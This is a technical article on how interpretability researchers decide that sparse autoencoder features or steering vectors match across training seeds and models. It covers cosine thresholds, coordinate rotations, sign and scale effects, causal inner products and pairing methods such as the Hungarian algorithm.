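# Thresholds for judging that interpretability features or steering directions match across models

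## What it means for two features or directions to match

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network computes internally. Much of this work involves looking for directions, which are patterns of internal activity that accompany something recognisable, such as Arabic script or a favourable opinion. After finding a direction in one network, researchers often want to know whether another network contains it too, or whether a fresh run of the same analysis would find it again. They usually compute a similarity between the two directions, most often the cosine of the angle between them, and call the pair a match when the cosine exceeds a threshold, commonly 0.7.

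How much such a match is worth depends on where the two directions came from, and on what the researchers mean by "the same".

### Activations, features and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activation. The model's design fixes the length of this list, called the width, which is 512 in Pythia-70m, a small research model, and several thousand in larger models. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and researchers often take activations from that total. A list of 512 numbers is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions. A direction is where such an arrow points, regardless of its length.

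Single coordinates of an activation rarely mean much on their own. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is that the network represents more properties than it has coordinates, and gives each property a direction of its own. To recover such directions they trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a much simpler network that rebuilds each activation x as a sum:

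x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector. Each d is a decoder vector, a direction of length one that the SAE has learned. Each f(x) is a coefficient, zero or positive, giving the strength of that direction in x. To compute it, the SAE takes the dot product of an encoder vector with the activation (after subtracting a constant), adds a bias, and replaces a negative result with zero. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping most coefficients at zero on any one token, which is why the autoencoder is called sparse. The full set of decoder vectors is the dictionary, and it usually has many more vectors than the activation has numbers. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on a layer of 512 neurons.

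A feature is a decoder vector together with the rule for when it is active. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a feature that is active on adverbs of frequency such as "often" and "sometimes". A number called the seed determines the random weights an SAE starts from, and training with a different seed may produce a different dictionary.

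Steering vectors come from a simpler procedure. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran positive and negative Yelp reviews through three language models and recorded the activation at the last token of each review. They then subtracted the mean activation for the negative reviews from the mean for the positive ones. Adding a multiple of this difference to a model's activations shifts its output towards positive sentiment. A steering vector has no encoder to determine which inputs it should be active on, so the user chooses where to add it and how strongly.

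### Why recurrence matters

A feature found in one training run may be specific to that run rather than a property of the model. Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of the features in an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, recurred under another seed. Bricken and colleagues treat recurrence as evidence that features are "replicable, reliable, recurring units of analysis", but they caution that a pattern consistently produced by the training method itself would also recur.

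Much of the work done with directions is also useful only if the directions carry over to other models. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists SAE features among the tools it tried when assessing the model's alignment before release. An auditor who has labelled thousands of features in one model would like to keep the labels for its successor. If the directions have changed, the auditor has to start labelling again or, worse, ends up with old labels on directions that mean something else. Steering raises the same issue. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that vectors for switching the output language worked well for some languages but not others when transferred between models.

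### Three kinds of comparison

The easiest case is two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model. Both reconstruct the same activations, so each coordinate of a decoder vector refers to the same thing in both dictionaries, and the cosine between two decoder vectors can be computed directly. Only the order of the features is arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose give the example of an SAE whose features have been shuffled. It computes the same function as the original, but comparing features with the same index would suggest that the two SAEs have little in common.

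Two steering vectors in one model also share coordinates, and they need no reordering because each is already labelled. Two vectors labelled "sentiment" can still point in different directions without either being wrong, because researchers may have computed them from different texts or by different methods. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that language vectors computed on one mathematics dataset improved results on another nearly as much as vectors computed on that second dataset. Sadeghi and Becker compared the plain difference of means with directions that also account for how much activations vary within each class. For truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models, the direction that best detected the concept was not the one that best changed the output.

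Different models use different coordinates. Their widths often differ too, and then the cosine is undefined, because a vector of 2,048 numbers has no dot product with one of 4,096. Researchers have to fit a map from one space to the other before they can compare directions. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) does this to move steering vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 into the 8B version.

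Mistakes are easier to make with models of equal width, because the cosine between their directions is defined even when it isn't meaningful. The term "cross-seed" adds to the confusion because it can mean two SAEs trained from different seeds on one model, where the raw cosine makes sense, or two models trained from different seeds, where it may not.

### An example with rotated coordinates

Suppose a toy model A has activations with three coordinates, and its activation on one review is (3, 1, 2). Its last layer scores positive sentiment by taking the dot product of the activation with the weights (2, 0, 1), which gives 2·3 + 0·1 + 1·2 = 8. Let A's sentiment direction be the first axis, (1, 0, 0).

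Model B begins as an exact copy of A, so the cosine between their sentiment directions is 1. We then rotate B's coordinates by 90 degrees about the third axis, so that every vector (x, y, z) becomes (−y, x, z). We apply this rotation to both the activations that the earlier layers produce and the weights of the last layer. B's activation on the same review is now (−1, 3, 2) and its weights are (0, 2, 1). The score is still 0·(−1) + 2·3 + 1·2 = 8, and the two models' scores also agree on every other input. But B's sentiment direction is now (0, 1, 0), and its cosine with A's direction, (1, 0, 0), is 0.

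The change of coordinates affects steering. Adding twice A's sentiment direction to A's activation gives (5, 1, 2) and raises the score from 8 to 12. Adding twice B's own sentiment direction to B's activation gives (−1, 5, 2) and also raises the score to 12. Adding A's vector unchanged to B's activation gives (1, 3, 2) and leaves the score at 8.

Comparing raw vectors by cosine can also produce a false match. The direction (1, 0, 0) in model B has a cosine of 1 with A's sentiment direction, but it corresponds to the reverse of A's second axis, which has no influence on the score. Applying the quarter-turn to A's directions before the comparison prevents both this false match and the failure to detect the true one.

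*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that a real transformer's residual stream can also be transformed by any orthogonal matrix Q, meaning any rotation or reflection, without changing the model's output. Every matrix that writes to the stream is multiplied by Q, and every matrix that reads from it by the transpose of Q. The two cancel because (hQ)(QᵀW) = hW for any activation h and any reading matrix W. The proof requires a normalisation step between layers that only rescales each vector, as the common RMSNorm does. An older variant, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and so singles out one direction, but *SliceGPT* shows how to convert a LayerNorm model to RMSNorm without changing its output. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tested random rotations on a trained model with 200 million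 parameters and width 1,280. On average they raised its loss by a tiny amount, far less than the loss varies between training seeds.

Training may not pick a model's coordinates at random, even though the model could use any rotated set of them. In trained transformers, a few coordinates take on extremely large values, which Elhage and colleagues investigated as a sign that the choice is not random. They suspect that the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, is the cause. The theorem also does not imply that two independently trained models differ only by a rotation.

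McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, uses nine training runs of Pythia-70m to argue that rotation accounts for most of the difference between runs. An SAE trained on one run reconstructed the middle and later layers of another run worse than a constant vector would have. After McCann fitted a single rotation for each pair of models at each layer, the same SAE recovered 85% to 99% of the variance. This single-author preprint calls for some caution because it also reports raw decoder cosines above 0.9 between SAEs trained on different runs. Those cosines should be close to zero if the coordinates differ by a random rotation. Starting the SAEs from the same random weights might explain the high values, but that is a guess. The reconstruction results do not depend on those cosines.

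### Three meanings of "the same"

Even with shared coordinates, two features can match in one respect and not in another. They can point in the same direction, activate on the same inputs, or have the same effect on the output. Decoder cosine measures only how closely their directions agree.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) shows that two features can have the same decoder direction without having nearly the same effect. It uses SAEs trained on vision models, which hold one activation for each image patch. To measure a feature's effect, Li removes its contribution from every patch at one layer, runs the remaining layers, and records how the output changes. Li then does the same with the feature's counterpart in another SAE and compares the two changes. To check the method, Li copies trained SAEs and reassigns the encoder vectors among the features while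 leaving every decoder vector in place. Each feature then has a decoder cosine of exactly 1 with its counterpart but is active on different patches, and none of these pairs passes the test for having nearly the same effect.

A formula from the same work shows how direction and activity combine. The squared difference between what two features add to a layer, relative to the squared size of what one of them adds, is

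1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two features' coefficients across all patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. The error is near zero only if all three are near 1. Suppose that two features point in exactly the same direction and are equally strong, but that their activity agrees only halfway, with ρ = 0.5. The error is then 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which is what a counterpart that added nothing at all (r = 0) would score.

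Two features can also be active on the same tokens but differ in their effects on the output. Bricken and colleagues compared features from two separately trained one-layer transformers and found a pair that was active on almost exactly the same tokens, abbreviations for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation between the features' effects on the scores of possible next tokens was negative, because of small effects on tokens that were too improbable to matter. Both features strongly promote the full stop that comes next in such citations. When Bricken and colleagues counted only effects on the tokens that actually followed, features with similar activity also tended to have similar effects, and they concluded that activity was a good stand-in for both. Their conclusion covers one-layer models, where no later layers intervene between a feature and the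 output.

For steering vectors the question of activity mostly falls away, as they have no rule for when to be active. Direction and effect remain.

### The usual procedure

Studies differ in detail, but most of them go through four steps.

1. Choose a coefficient. The cosine between decoder vectors is the common choice. Paulo and Belrose compute it for encoder vectors as well. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) takes its absolute value, so that two vectors pointing in opposite directions count as alike.
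2. Align the coordinates. Two SAEs on the same layer need no alignment. For models of different widths, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits an orthogonal Procrustes map, the rotation or reflection that brings one set of vectors closest to another, on some concepts and tests it on others.
3. Pair the features. Two dictionaries of 32,768 features, the size that Paulo and Belrose used on the model Pythia-160M, yield more than a billion cosines. The Hungarian algorithm picks the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.
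4. Apply a threshold. Pairs above it count as the same feature, and the study reports the share of features that have a match.

Paulo and Belrose give examples of pairs that show what the last step does. In a pair with a similarity of 0.75, the features from both SAEs are active on percent signs. In a pair with a similarity of 0.44, one feature is active on abbreviated place and institution names in legal citations, and the other on punctuation marks. These examples do not test the 0.7 threshold, because Paulo and Belrose selected them differently on each side of it. Above 0.7 they looked for pairs in which both features had good explanations, and below it for pairs in which only one did.

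Studies that report the share of features matching at the same threshold can also be counting different things. Paulo and Belrose call a feature shared only if its encoder and decoder vectors both match it to the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) counts a feature as found again if any decoder vector in the other dictionary reaches 0.7, even when several features match the same vector.

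## How similarity coefficients treat sign and scale

A cosine reduces two long lists of numbers to a single number, so very different pairs of lists can get the same score. Psychologists encountered this problem decades before interpretability researchers did, because they use the same formula to compare the results of factor analysis, a statistical method that explains the answers to many questionnaire items by a few underlying traits, called factors. A factor's loading on an item is a number that gives how strongly, and in which direction, the answers vary with the trait. An extraversion factor might have a large positive loading on "is talkative", a negative one on "is reserved" and a loading near zero on "worries a lot".

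### One formula in two fields

For two vectors a and b in activation space, the cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² · Σ bᵢ²)

For the loadings x and y of two factors on the same items, the congruence coefficient is

φ(x, y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² · Σ yᵢ²)

The cosine and the congruence coefficient have the same formula, apart from the letters used. The index i runs over the coordinates of activation space in the cosine and over questionnaire items in the congruence coefficient. An item such as "is talkative" means something by itself, but a single activation coordinate usually does not, so some remedies that work for questionnaires fail for neural networks.

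The Pearson correlation subtracts the means x̄ and ȳ of the two lists first:

r(x, y) = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²)

*A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* (Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues, 2020) describes the Pearson correlation as the cosine of the angle between two centred vectors. All three coefficients range from −1 to 1.

In work on neural networks, "centring" often means subtracting the mean activation over many inputs from every activation, which cancels any constant shift of the whole space. Pearson's r instead subtracts the mean of a vector's own coordinates, and for a decoder vector that mean depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

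### Vectors with only positive entries

Pinneau and Newhouse (1964), in *Measures of Invariance and Comparability in Factor Analysis for Fixed Variables*, gave an example of what can go wrong without centring. One factor has loadings of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 on four items, and another has loadings of 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The products of the paired loadings sum to 0.21 and each factor's squared loadings sum to 0.30, so the congruence coefficient is 0.21/0.30 = 0.70, even though the item with the highest loading on the second factor has the lowest on the first. Pearson's r, which centres the loadings first, is −0.80.

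The congruence coefficient is 0.70 because both sets of loadings average 0.25, which contributes 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25 to the sum of products, while the deviations from the average contribute only −0.04. Even if the second set is in exactly the opposite order to the first, so that r is −1, the coefficient only falls to 0.67. Pinneau and Newhouse warned that the first factors of two studies would almost always look congruent when extracted by the centroid method, which was common at the time, because most items had large positive loadings on the first factor.

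Correlating the loadings can mislead, because centring them removes the meaning of a zero loading. Pinneau and Newhouse imagine one factor with loadings from 0 to 0.85 and another with loadings from −0.85 to 0.85, distributed in the same way. Pearson's r then treats a loading of 0 on the first factor, which means the item is unrelated to it, as equivalent to a loading of −0.85 on the second, which means the item strongly opposes it. They preferred to correlate the scores that the two factors give to the same people.

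Because SAE coefficients are never negative, two features that are active on most tokens can have a high cosine between their coefficients even if they rise and fall at different times. The effect is weaker for features that are active on few tokens, since most of the products are then zero. *Towards Universality* (2024), which compares features of the language models Pythia and Mamba by their activity on a million tokens, uses Pearson's r, which removes the effect of the averages. Decoder vectors don't normally have this problem because their coordinates have both signs.

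### Which changes leave the coefficients alone

| Change | Cosine and congruence | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply one vector by a positive number | Same | Same |
| Reverse the sign of one vector | Reverses sign | Reverses sign |
| Reverse the sign of the same entry in both vectors | Same | Usually changes |
| Add a constant to every entry of one vector | Usually changes | Same |
| Rotate both vectors together | Same | Usually changes |
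| Apply a general invertible linear map to both | Usually changes | Usually changes |

Rescaling one axis, as in the last row, can change the cosine a lot. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. Stretching the first axis by a factor of 3 turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Stretching the second axis instead gives −0.8. Changing the units on one axis can therefore move a pair from a cosine of 0 to above a threshold of 0.7.

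Whether that matters depends on which coordinate changes a network allows. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, propose that a claim about a model should hold under every coordinate change that leaves the model's output unchanged. Rotating the residual stream is one such change, and it preserves cosine similarity.

In an attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, two sets of weights can compute the same function but give different cosines between the same two tokens' keys. The head computes a query vector and a key vector for each token, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much information passes between them. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix, and all the keys by the transpose of its inverse, preserves every dot product but can change the cosine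 between two keys to almost any value. Many current models encode a token's position by rotating queries and keys, which rules out some of these changes, but Yao and colleagues show that the remaining ones can still alter the cosine.

### Strength

Multiplying a vector by a positive number does not change its cosine with any other vector, so cosine does not measure strength. In toy model A, adding the steering vector (2, 0, 0) raises the sentiment score by 4. The vector (20, 0, 0) has a cosine of 1 with it but raises the score by 40.

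Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, which is harmless for some uses of a direction. In work cited by Yao and colleagues, Arditi and colleagues use a single difference-of-means vector in two ways to study how language models refuse requests. To induce refusal, they add the vector to the activations at its full length. To prevent refusal, they remove the activations' component along the vector's direction, so its length doesn't matter. A vector from another source that has a cosine of 1 with this one will work equally well for removal, but may be far too weak or too strong for addition.

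Published steering strengths are hard to compare for the same reason. According to Yao and colleagues, Contrastive Activation Addition scales the vectors for different behaviours to a common length, while Activation Addition leaves each vector at its original length, so a coefficient of 2 doesn't represent the same steering strength in both methods.

Some differences in length are meaningless in an SAE. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector and bias by any positive number, such as 4, multiplies every coefficient f(x) by the same number. Dividing the decoder vector d by that number then leaves the feature's contribution f(x)·d unchanged. Paulo and Belrose mention this freedom in a footnote and note that standard SAE training removes it by fixing every decoder vector at length one. Without that rule, training could reduce a penalty on the size of the coefficients without changing the reconstruction,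 by lengthening the decoder vectors and shrinking the encoder vectors and biases to match.

The exchange is exact only when whether a feature is active doesn't depend on the other features. Many newer SAEs are TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest coefficients on each token and set the rest to zero. In these SAEs, enlarging one feature's encoder vector can push another feature out of the top k.

With every decoder vector at length one, all the information about strength is in the coefficients. One feature may typically have a coefficient of 0.5 and its counterpart in another SAE a coefficient of 50, and their decoder cosine can still be 1. (Li's formula for the error at a layer brings the difference back through the ratio r.)

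Because cosine similarity divides by length, it also treats a nearly zero vector like any other, and it is undefined for a vector of length zero. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* faced this problem because its penalty on large weights shrank most features to nothing. In one SAE with 16,384 features, only 1,699 counted as alive, meaning that the cosine between their encoder and decoder vectors was above 0.1. The share of features that match is hard to interpret without knowing whether the denominator includes the collapsed ones.

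### When a reversed sign matters

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. If v is such a direction, so is −v, because the activations vary equally along both. The coefficients change sign with the vector, so their product stays the same. The sign a program returns is therefore arbitrary. A cosine of −0.95 between two principal components indicates as close a match as 0.95, so taking the absolute value is correct.

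A feature in an ordinary SAE cannot have a negative coefficient, so the sign of its vectors matters. Suppose a feature has encoder vector e, decoder vector d and no bias, and its mirror image has −e and −d. The original is active when the activation's dot product with e is positive, and the mirror image when it is negative, so they are never active on the same token. If the original is active on praise, the mirror image may well be active on criticism. Yet the absolute cosine is 1 for both their encoder and decoder vectors, so the pair would pass even an absolute-cosine test that requires both to match.

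A steering vector's sign comes from the labels, so a researcher who swaps the two sets of examples when subtracting their means gets the opposite vector. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) handles this by giving each concept an order, such as male⇒female, and treating only positive multiples of a vector as the same representation. Once two studies have agreed on the order, a cosine of −0.9 between their vectors is a serious disagreement, because one of the vectors will steer the model the wrong way.

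### Signed and absolute cosines in SAE studies

Studies of SAE features differ on whether to keep the sign of cosine similarity. Paulo and Belrose describe their measure simply as cosine similarity, which keeps the sign. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which looks for the most similar feature in the other dictionary, does the same. So does *PhysSAE* (2026), which trains SAEs on networks that solve differential equations and reports the shares of pairs with similarity above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* takes absolute values but otherwise follows Paulo and Belrose.

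Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, also take absolute values, and they give a reason. They count two dictionaries as equivalent if each vector in one is a non-zero multiple of its counterpart in the other, and the multiple may be negative. Their score, which comes from independent component analysis, a related method for separating mixed signals, is the mean absolute cosine over the best one-to-one pairing:

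(1/n) · Σ |aᵢ·bⱼ| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖bⱼ‖)

where the sum runs over the n pairs (i, j). They explain that the cosine takes care of positive multiples and the absolute value takes care of the sign.

Ignoring the sign of the cosine makes sense when coefficients can be negative, because reversing a vector and all its coefficients describes the same data equally well. Song and colleagues test their score on artificial data of this kind, drawing each active feature's coefficient from a normal distribution, so about half of the coefficients are negative. An SAE that sets negative coefficients to zero cannot produce the reversed coefficients, so the signed cosine seems the better default for such SAEs.

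The absolute value can also change which features are paired. Suppose a feature has a cosine of 0.6 with one candidate and −0.8 with another, and the threshold for a match is 0.7. With signed cosine, the first candidate is the nearest but falls below the threshold, whereas with absolute values the second is the nearest and counts as a match. Using absolute values is equivalent to adding a reversed copy of every vector to the other dictionary, so when a study simply looks for the nearest vector, they can only raise the share of features with a match. A study that uses absolute values could show how much they matter by reporting how many of its matched pairs have a negative cosine.

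### Absolute values item by item

Taking the absolute value of a congruence coefficient does not correct for sign differences on only some items. These differences can arise with questionnaires, because researchers often word some items negatively and reverse the answers before the analysis. If one team reverses the answers and another doesn't, the loadings on those items will have opposite signs. For example, the loadings (0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.6, −0.5, −0.6) can describe the same factor, but their products partly cancel, and the congruence coefficient is 0.24/1.46, or about 0.16.

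Lovik and colleagues propose taking the absolute value of each product before adding:

ψ(x, y) = Σ |xᵢyᵢ| / √(Σ xᵢ² · Σ yᵢ²)

In the example, this gives 1. They tried the modified coefficient on personality questionnaire answers from 7,533 members of 4,460 families in Flanders. They drew 1,000 subsamples with one person per family, extracted five factors from each, and paired the factors of different subsamples by their highest coefficient. About 40% of the loadings were negative. By their count, the ordinary congruence coefficient produced 99 mismatches, Pearson's r produced 97, and the modified coefficient produced 1.

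The drawback is that the modified coefficient also gives unrelated factors much higher scores. Across all the comparisons, the ordinary coefficient went as low as −0.88, while the modified one never fell below 0.23. In simulations where items loaded on other factors about as strongly as on their own, the ordinary coefficient made fewer mistakes. The modified coefficient is also not the cosine of the angle between the two factors, and factor analysts derived the thresholds of 0.85 and 0.95 for the ordinary coefficient, not the modified one.

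The modified coefficient gives higher scores because it takes the absolute value of each product. This is the same as making all the loadings positive and then computing the ordinary congruence coefficient, so the modified coefficient has the weakness that Pinneau and Newhouse described.

The modification would be a mistake for directions in activation space. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, yet their modified coefficient is 1. Rotating both by 45 degrees puts each on its own axis, and the coefficient drops to 0. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space have a cosine near 0 but a modified coefficient of about 2/π, or 0.64. Treating questionnaire items one at a time is sensible because each item has a fixed identity, which the coordinates of a residual stream lack.

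### An inner product that does not depend on the coordinates

Park and colleagues argue that a language model's training does not determine which cosine is the right one. The probability a model gives to y as the next word after a text x is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x) is the model's final vector for the text and γ(y) is its vector for the word. If every γ(y) is replaced by Aγ(y) and every λ(x) by A⁻ᵀλ(x), where A is any invertible matrix and A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of its inverse, the dot products stay the same, and so do the probabilities. Training depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it does not favour one A over another. But the cosine between two directions in the space of word vectors depends on A, as in the example of the stretched axes.

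Their remedy is to replace the dot product in ordinary cosine similarity with a causal inner product, under which any two concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. For example, English⇒French and male⇒female can vary independently because the words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of the two languages and two genders.

To find one, Park and colleagues assume that independent concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary: learning that a random word is French tells you almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This narrows the choice without settling it. A model of width d still leaves d numbers free, and Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for fixing them. They take the simplest option,

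⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v

where C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, a table of how much each coordinate varies over the vocabulary and how the coordinates vary together.

This product does not depend on A. A change of coordinates turns u into Au, v into Av and C into ACAᵀ, and the matrices cancel:

(Au)ᵀ(ACAᵀ)⁻¹(Av) = uᵀC⁻¹v

Suppose the word vectors in the earlier example vary equally along both axes before the stretch. The stretch makes their variance along the first axis 9 times as large, so the product of (3, 1) and (3, −1) is 9/9 − 1/1 = 0, the same as before.

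The same approach helps when comparing a probe with a steering vector. A probe is a vector whose dot product with an activation detects a concept. Yao and colleagues stress that probes and steering vectors respond to a change of coordinates in opposite ways. If both are (1, 1), their cosine is 1. Stretching the first axis by 3 turns the steering vector into (3, 1), but the probe has to become (1/3, 1) to give the same readings, so the cosine falls to 0.6. Park and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a causal inner product converts one kind of vector into the other.

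They tested their choice on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, using 27 concepts estimated from word pairs. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, and the exceptions mostly had related meanings, such as concepts about verbs. Adding the male⇒female vector to the model's final vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king" without making "King" more likely relative to "king".

The perpendicular concepts are weaker evidence than they look. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the same pattern appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. Multiplying by C⁻¹ evens out the spread of the word vectors, and most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular anyway. These effects explain the steering result less easily.

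*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) still builds on the causal inner product, but that inner product has mattered less for matching SAE features, most of which come from intermediate layers. Park and colleagues worked only with the vectors at the model's output and left intermediate layers to future work. Their inner product also does not put two models into the same coordinates. If the word vectors of two models differ by an invertible matrix, rescaling each model by its own covariance reduces the difference to a rotation or reflection, which researchers still have to find.

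## Pairing features and aligning the spaces of different models

Before applying a threshold, researchers have to decide which feature of one dictionary to compare with which feature of the other. If the dictionaries come from different models, researchers also have to map the vectors into common coordinates. The choices made in both steps can change the number of matches even when the features stay the same.

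### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one pairing

The simplest rule pairs each feature in dictionary A with the feature in dictionary B that has the highest cosine with it, so several features in A may share a partner. A one-to-one pairing gives each feature in A its own partner, and the best such pairing has the highest total cosine. Ten features in each dictionary allow more than 3.6 million pairings, but the Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn developed in 1955, finds the best one without trying them all. The number of steps it takes typically grows with the cube of the number of features, according to *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026). Going from 32,768 features to 131,072 therefore multiplies the work by 64, compared with 16 for the simplest rule.

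Three features are enough to make the two rules disagree. Suppose these are the cosines between two small dictionaries:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

A1 and A2 both have B1 as their nearest neighbour, and A3 has B3. All three cosines are above 0.7. In a one-to-one pairing, only one of A1 and A2 can be paired with B1. Using the second-nearest neighbour instead lowers the cosine by 0.30 for A1 and by 0.50 for A2, so the Hungarian algorithm moves A1. The total cosine is 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.75 = 2.15, and no other pairing exceeds 1.95. This pairing separates A1 and B1, the most similar pair in the table, so A1 counts as unmatched at a threshold of 0.7 even though its cosine with B1 is 0.90.

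*Semantic Convergence* (2025), which compares SAE features of different language models, instead builds its one-to-one pairing greedily. It pairs the two most similar features, one from each model, sets them aside, and repeats with the rest. It measures similarity by correlations between activations rather than cosines between vectors. In the example, greedy pairing keeps A1 with B1 but pairs A2 with B2, at a similarity of 0.30. A stricter rule keeps only mutual nearest neighbours, meaning pairs in which each feature is the other's closest match, and leaves A2 unpaired.

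| Rule | Pairs | Mean cosine | Features in A matched at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | A1–B1, A2–B1, A3–B3 | 0.82 | A1, A2, A3 |
| Hungarian | A1–B2, A2–B1, A3–B3 | 0.72 | A2, A3 |
| Greedy | A1–B1, A2–B2, A3–B3 | 0.65 | A1, A3 |
| Mutual neighbours | A1–B1, A3–B3 | 0.83 | A1, A3 |

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also counts "exclusive" pairs, in which neither feature has any other partner above the threshold. Lowering the threshold can reduce this count, even though it normally produces more matches. In the example, A1–B1 is exclusive at a threshold of 0.85, so the count is one. At 0.78, A2–B1 also passes, so B1 has two partners and the count falls to zero.

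With real dictionaries, the choice between nearest neighbours and the Hungarian algorithm has mattered much less than in this example. Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian algorithm paired the vast majority of features with their nearest neighbours, and that the share of features above 0.7 hardly changed when they switched rules. They still prefer one-to-one pairing as the more principled method. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* uses nearest neighbours because they require less computation and give a separate stability value for each feature. When it repeats the analysis with the Hungarian algorithm as a check, 97.8% of the features in either matched set are in both. Both results come from SAEs trained on similar activations from different seeds. They are weaker evidence about dictionaries of very different sizes, where one-to-one pairing has to leave many features unmatched.

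### Summary scores

Researchers usually condense the paired cosines into one number. The mean maximum cosine similarity, which *FaithfulSAE* (2025) traces to Sharkey and colleagues, averages the nearest-neighbour values:

(1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)

where n is the number of features in A. Its value depends on which dictionary comes first. In the example it is 0.82 from A's side, but from B's side the highest cosines are 0.90, 0.60 and 0.75, which average 0.75. With a small dictionary and a large one the gap can be much wider, because every feature in the small one has many candidates to choose from.

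Song and colleagues recommend the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which is the mean absolute cosine over the best one-to-one pairing. Despite its name, it doesn't subtract any means. The score is the same whichever dictionary comes first, and in the example it is 0.72. Song and colleagues define PW-MCC for dictionaries of equal size, but their general formula also covers unequal sizes. It pairs only as many features as the smaller dictionary has and ignores the rest. If every vector of a small dictionary reappears in one ten times as large, the score is 1, although nine-tenths of the larger dictionary has no counterpart.

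A third option is the fraction of features whose paired cosine exceeds a threshold. *FaithfulSAE* calls this the shared feature ratio and, like Paulo and Belrose, calls the features below the threshold orphans. Two comparisons can have the same average cosine but very different fractions. If every pair has a cosine of 0.7 in one comparison, and half of the pairs have a cosine of 1 and half have 0.4 in another, the average is 0.7 in both. But the share of pairs at or above 0.7 is 100% in the first and 50% in the second. A histogram of the cosines would show the difference.

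### One feature against several

A one-to-one pairing assumes that both dictionaries divide up the activations the same way. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work in which a larger SAE replaced a feature of a smaller one with several more specific features. For instance, separate features for commas, full stops and question marks might replace a feature that is active on all punctuation. At best, the Hungarian algorithm pairs the general feature with one of the three, and either pairs the other two with whatever features remain or leaves them unpaired.

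*SEMASIA* (2026) shows this happening with clusters of examples rather than SAE features. It clusters the examples in each of two models and pairs the clusters with the Hungarian algorithm. Four of the five pairs make sense, matching animals with animals and vehicles with vehicles. The fifth doesn't, because one model spreads transport-related concepts over several clusters while the other keeps them in one. Nearest-neighbour matching would handle this kind of merger better because several features can share a partner, but it would still miss a split because it gives each feature only one partner.

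*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) compares sets of features found in Reddit posts. It links every two features whose similarity reaches a threshold, then classifies each connected group. A group with one feature from each set is a match. A group with one feature from one set and several from the other is a split or a merger, depending on which set has the single feature. When a group has several features from each set, the Hungarian algorithm picks the main pairs, and the remaining links count as splits or mergers.

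In the three-by-three example, with a threshold of 0.7, this method finds that A1 and A2 have merged into B1, A3 matches B3, and B2 has no match. This seems a better description than any of the four pairings in the table above. But the result depends on the threshold even more than before. At 0.6, A1 also links to B2, so A1, A2, B1 and B2 become one group. In a dictionary of many thousands of features, a low threshold could link most of them into one group.

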